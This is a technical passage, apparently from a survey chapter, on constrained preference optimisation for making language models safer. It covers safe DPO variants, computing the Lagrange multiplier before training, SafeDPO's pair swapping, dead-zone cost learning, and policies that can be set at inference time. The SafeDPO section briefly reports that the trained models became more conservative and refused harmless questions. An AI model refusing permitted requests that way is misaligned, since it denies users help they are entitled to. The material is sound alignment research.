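One can add a cost limit by replacing the reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost, but the recorded preferences don't reflect this combined score. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) solves this by scoring the recorded responses with existing reward and cost models and generating new preferences from the scores. Suppose a detailed answer has reward 3 and cost 2, while a refusal has reward 1 and cost −1. At λ = 0, the detailed answer is preferred with probability σ(2), or 88%. At λ = 1, the combined scores are 1 and 2, so the probability falls to 27%.

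The method then trains the language model, estimates its cost, adjusts λ and repeats. The human labels stay fixed, but every new λ requires more training of a large model, and estimating the cost normally requires new responses from it.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) splits the work into two stages. Write g = −c for safety. The best policy for r + λg is

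π_ref exp((r + λg)/β) = [π_ref exp(r/β)] · exp(g/(β/λ)),

apart from a constant for each prompt. The square bracket is the policy trained for helpfulness alone. One can therefore train for helpfulness with weight β, then train the result for safety with weight β/λ, using it as the new reference model. With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, the second stage uses 0.05. The order of the stages makes no difference in theory. This method still needs a value for λ, and a designer who guesses it has returned to a fixed penalty.

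### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, showed how to calculate λ before training the language model. With a cost limit κ, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = E_π[r] − λ(E_π[c] − κ) − β D_KL(π‖π_ref).

For any fixed λ, the best policy is already known from the formula behind DPO:

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((r − λc)/β).

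Putting this policy back into L gives the dual function

d(λ) = λκ + β E_x[ln E_ref[exp((r − λc)/β)]],

where E_x averages over prompts and E_ref averages over the reference model's responses. The trained policy no longer appears, so its cost can be calculated without running it. The algorithm collects responses from the reference model, scores them once, and gives each one the weight exp((r − λc)/β). For each prompt, the weighted average cost is the cost that π_λ would have. The algorithm then updates λ in the usual way, which takes very little computation because λ is a single number and d is convex.

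Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with reward 2 and cost 1 half the time, and a refusal with reward 0 and cost 0 otherwise. Let β = 1 and κ = 0.1. The policy π_λ gives the harmful answer with probability σ(2 − λ). This probability is 88% at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 2 and 10% at λ = 4.2, so λ* is about 4.2. The language model then needs training only once, with the reward r − 4.2c.

The divergence term also prevents the oscillation seen in the two-route robot example, because a small error in the multiplier λ has only a small effect. Setting λ to 4 instead of 4.2 raises the harmful share from 10% to 12%.

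Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They collected 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated λ for eight limits, each expressed as an improvement in safety over the reference model. After training, the measured improvements were close to the predictions, and the models nearly satisfied the constraints. The same cost model supplied the training signal and the test scores, so this is a good test of the calculation but not of real harm. In GPT-4's evaluations, which are a more independent check, the method balanced safety and helpfulness better than the alternatives, including Safe RLHF.

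The calculated λ became stable with about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too high with fewer than 100 responses per prompt, especially under strict limits. This is likely because reweighting can't supply a safe response that the sample lacks. If the reference model answers a prompt safely once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 128 responses has an 88% chance of including no safe one.

A second version of the method trains one language model on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the safety comparisons. It derives the scores from the two models' probabilities, so it needs no reward or cost model. This version performed slightly worse, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to inaccurate probabilities.

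Errors in the cost model can also cause the trained policy to exceed the cost limit. In Huang and colleagues' proof, the policy may violate the constraint by an amount proportional to the cost model's error on the reference model's responses, multiplied by a factor that grows as the new policy moves away from the reference model (distribution shift). *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) analyses a similar method for a fixed set of comparisons. Its bound includes a statistical error that depends on how well the data cover the relevant responses. Using four times as many comparisons halves this error, but running more optimisation steps does not reduce it.

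### SafeDPO: swapping and discarding pairs

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter requirement that no response may be unsafe. It assigns every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal policy never produces one. This removes the multiplier and the cost limit. The training data need only helpfulness preferences and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response. Before running DPO, the algorithm changes the recorded pairs as follows.

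- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the algorithm swaps them.
- If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.

Swapping pairs alone may suppress unsafe responses slowly, so the method also subtracts a margin Δ inside σ when a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response. The model then has to favour the safe response by more before the loss becomes small. For example, when the difference inside σ is 4 before the margin is subtracted, the loss gradient with respect to that difference is 2% of its maximum in ordinary DPO and 73% with Δ = 5. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the ideal solution. *BSO* (2026) objects that the margin is a heuristic they added instead of deriving it from the objective.

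The proof requires the reference model to have some minimum chance of responding safely to each prompt. Even then, a real language model can only approach the ideal policy, because its output layer gives every word a positive probability. The model also learns little about a prompt whose recorded responses are all unsafe, because the algorithm discards those pairs. The robot whose records contain no detour has a similar problem.

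Kim and colleagues trained on about 27,000 entries from a public dataset with the same kinds of labels as Safe RLHF, and tested models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters. In a conference presentation, they reported that nearly 100% of responses were safe, but that the models became more conservative. A conservative chatbot may refuse a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one, so they also tested for unnecessary refusals. In one comparison, they removed every pair whose preferred response was unsafe, much as BC-Safe deletes unsafe trajectories, and then ran ordinary DPO. They concluded that filtering alone was not enough and that training should actively penalise unsafe responses.

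Training on a fixed dataset can also lead to overfitting, where a model learns the recorded pairs but doesn't become as safe on new prompts as it is on those pairs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe this overfitting as severe in safety training in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They attribute it to models understanding one response in a pair better than the other, and they adjust how strongly training acts on each response.

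These ideas also apply to the policies in earlier sections. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) learns a policy from recorded preferences and safety labels. The labels define which policies are feasible, and a multiplier combines that constraint with the preferences. According to the paper, the two aims sometimes conflict and sometimes help each other.

### When the learned cost is too low

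A cost learned from comparisons can rank every example correctly and still make an unsafe policy look safe. If nine robot trips each cost 2 and a tenth costs 62, the average is 8, which exceeds a limit of 5. If the learned cost of the tenth trip is 12 instead, the ranking is still correct and every trip is still on the correct side of the limit, but the average is 3, which is within the limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that Bradley–Terry models tend to make this kind of error. True costs often have a heavy tail, because one collision can leave a robot in a position where more follow. But once a model has put an unsafe trajectory well above the threshold, raising its cost further barely reduces the loss. At a learned cost of 5, the model already gives a 99.3% probability that the trajectory is unsafe.

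Their remedy is a dead zone, which requires unsafe trajectories to score above some δ > 0 instead of merely above zero. They tested it with a multiplier method in Safety-Gymnasium and compared it with the cost learning from Safe RLHF and with a policy trained on the true costs. The table gives the average true cost on the three navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | With dead zone |
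|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

Across Goal, Button, Push and three locomotion tasks, the ordinary model led to an average cost above the limit on five of the six, while the dead-zone version stayed within it on all six. The safer policy earned almost as much reward on Goal and Button but about a fifth less on Push. A dead zone of δ = 0.1 was too small to help much, and δ = 2 made the policy too cautious.

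These policies were trained online, and the researchers kept labelling some new trajectories to correct the cost model. Without those labels, the dead-zone version's cost rose to 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push, both above the limit. A fixed set of preferences was therefore not enough on either task, even though the policy could still train in the simulator.

The evidence for language models is weaker. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the dead zone raised the share of comparisons won on harmlessness from 76.5% to 82.1%, but the average learned cost barely changed, from −2.97 to −3.03. The argument about collisions also applies less clearly to a single response, which has no later steps where more harm could occur.

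Li and colleagues assume that human feedback contains no errors or inconsistencies, but the crowdworkers for Safe RLHF disagreed on about a third of safety judgements. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Its 14% error rate is far above the 2.45% of responses that people found harmful, so a cost model like this can guide training but cannot reliably confirm that harm is so rare.

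### One definition of harm

The cost model also determines what counts as harm. In Safe RLHF, it combines all 14 categories of harm into one number. If a game studio wants to allow violent dialogue, or a school wants to ban it along with all talk of gambling, neither can do so by changing the cost limit.

Some methods set the trade-off between reward and cost when the model is used, not during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) instead adds a safety state, an idea from Saute RL, and aims to satisfy the constraint with probability one without using a multiplier. Neither method changes how the cost model scores harm, so any safety guarantee is only as reliable as those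 scores.

Recorded text is easier to relabel than a robot's sensor readings because a person or another model can judge an old response under new rules. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains directly from a written safety policy, such as a regulation or a company's guidelines. A teacher model receives the document, and a student model learns to behave like the teacher without seeing the document. This avoids collecting new examples and preferences by hand, but changing the document requires training the student again.

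*Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) keeps the policy as an input. An operator describes the permitted risks in ordinary language in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's message. The studio and the school could then use the same model with different descriptions, much as RADT accepts different regions in its prompt. The paper's training method, CoSAlign, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and description, in which one response is preferred over the other.

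Without such training, even a capable model follows written safety descriptions poorly. The researchers removed the safety training from GPT-4o, which lowered its score on a general test of instruction following only from 9.03 to 8.98. Given written safety descriptions and a few examples, the model still did not follow the descriptions effectively. CoSAlign's first stage, which only imitates good responses, worked better than removing the safety training.

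Following an unfamiliar policy is even harder. The examples in the GPT-4o test came from training data with the same permitted categories as the description being tested, but an operator who invents a new combination of categories may have no such examples. Compliance is also harder to check than it is for RADT, where a program can test whether a robot entered a box. Deciding whether a scene is "violent but not gratuitous" takes a person or another learned model.
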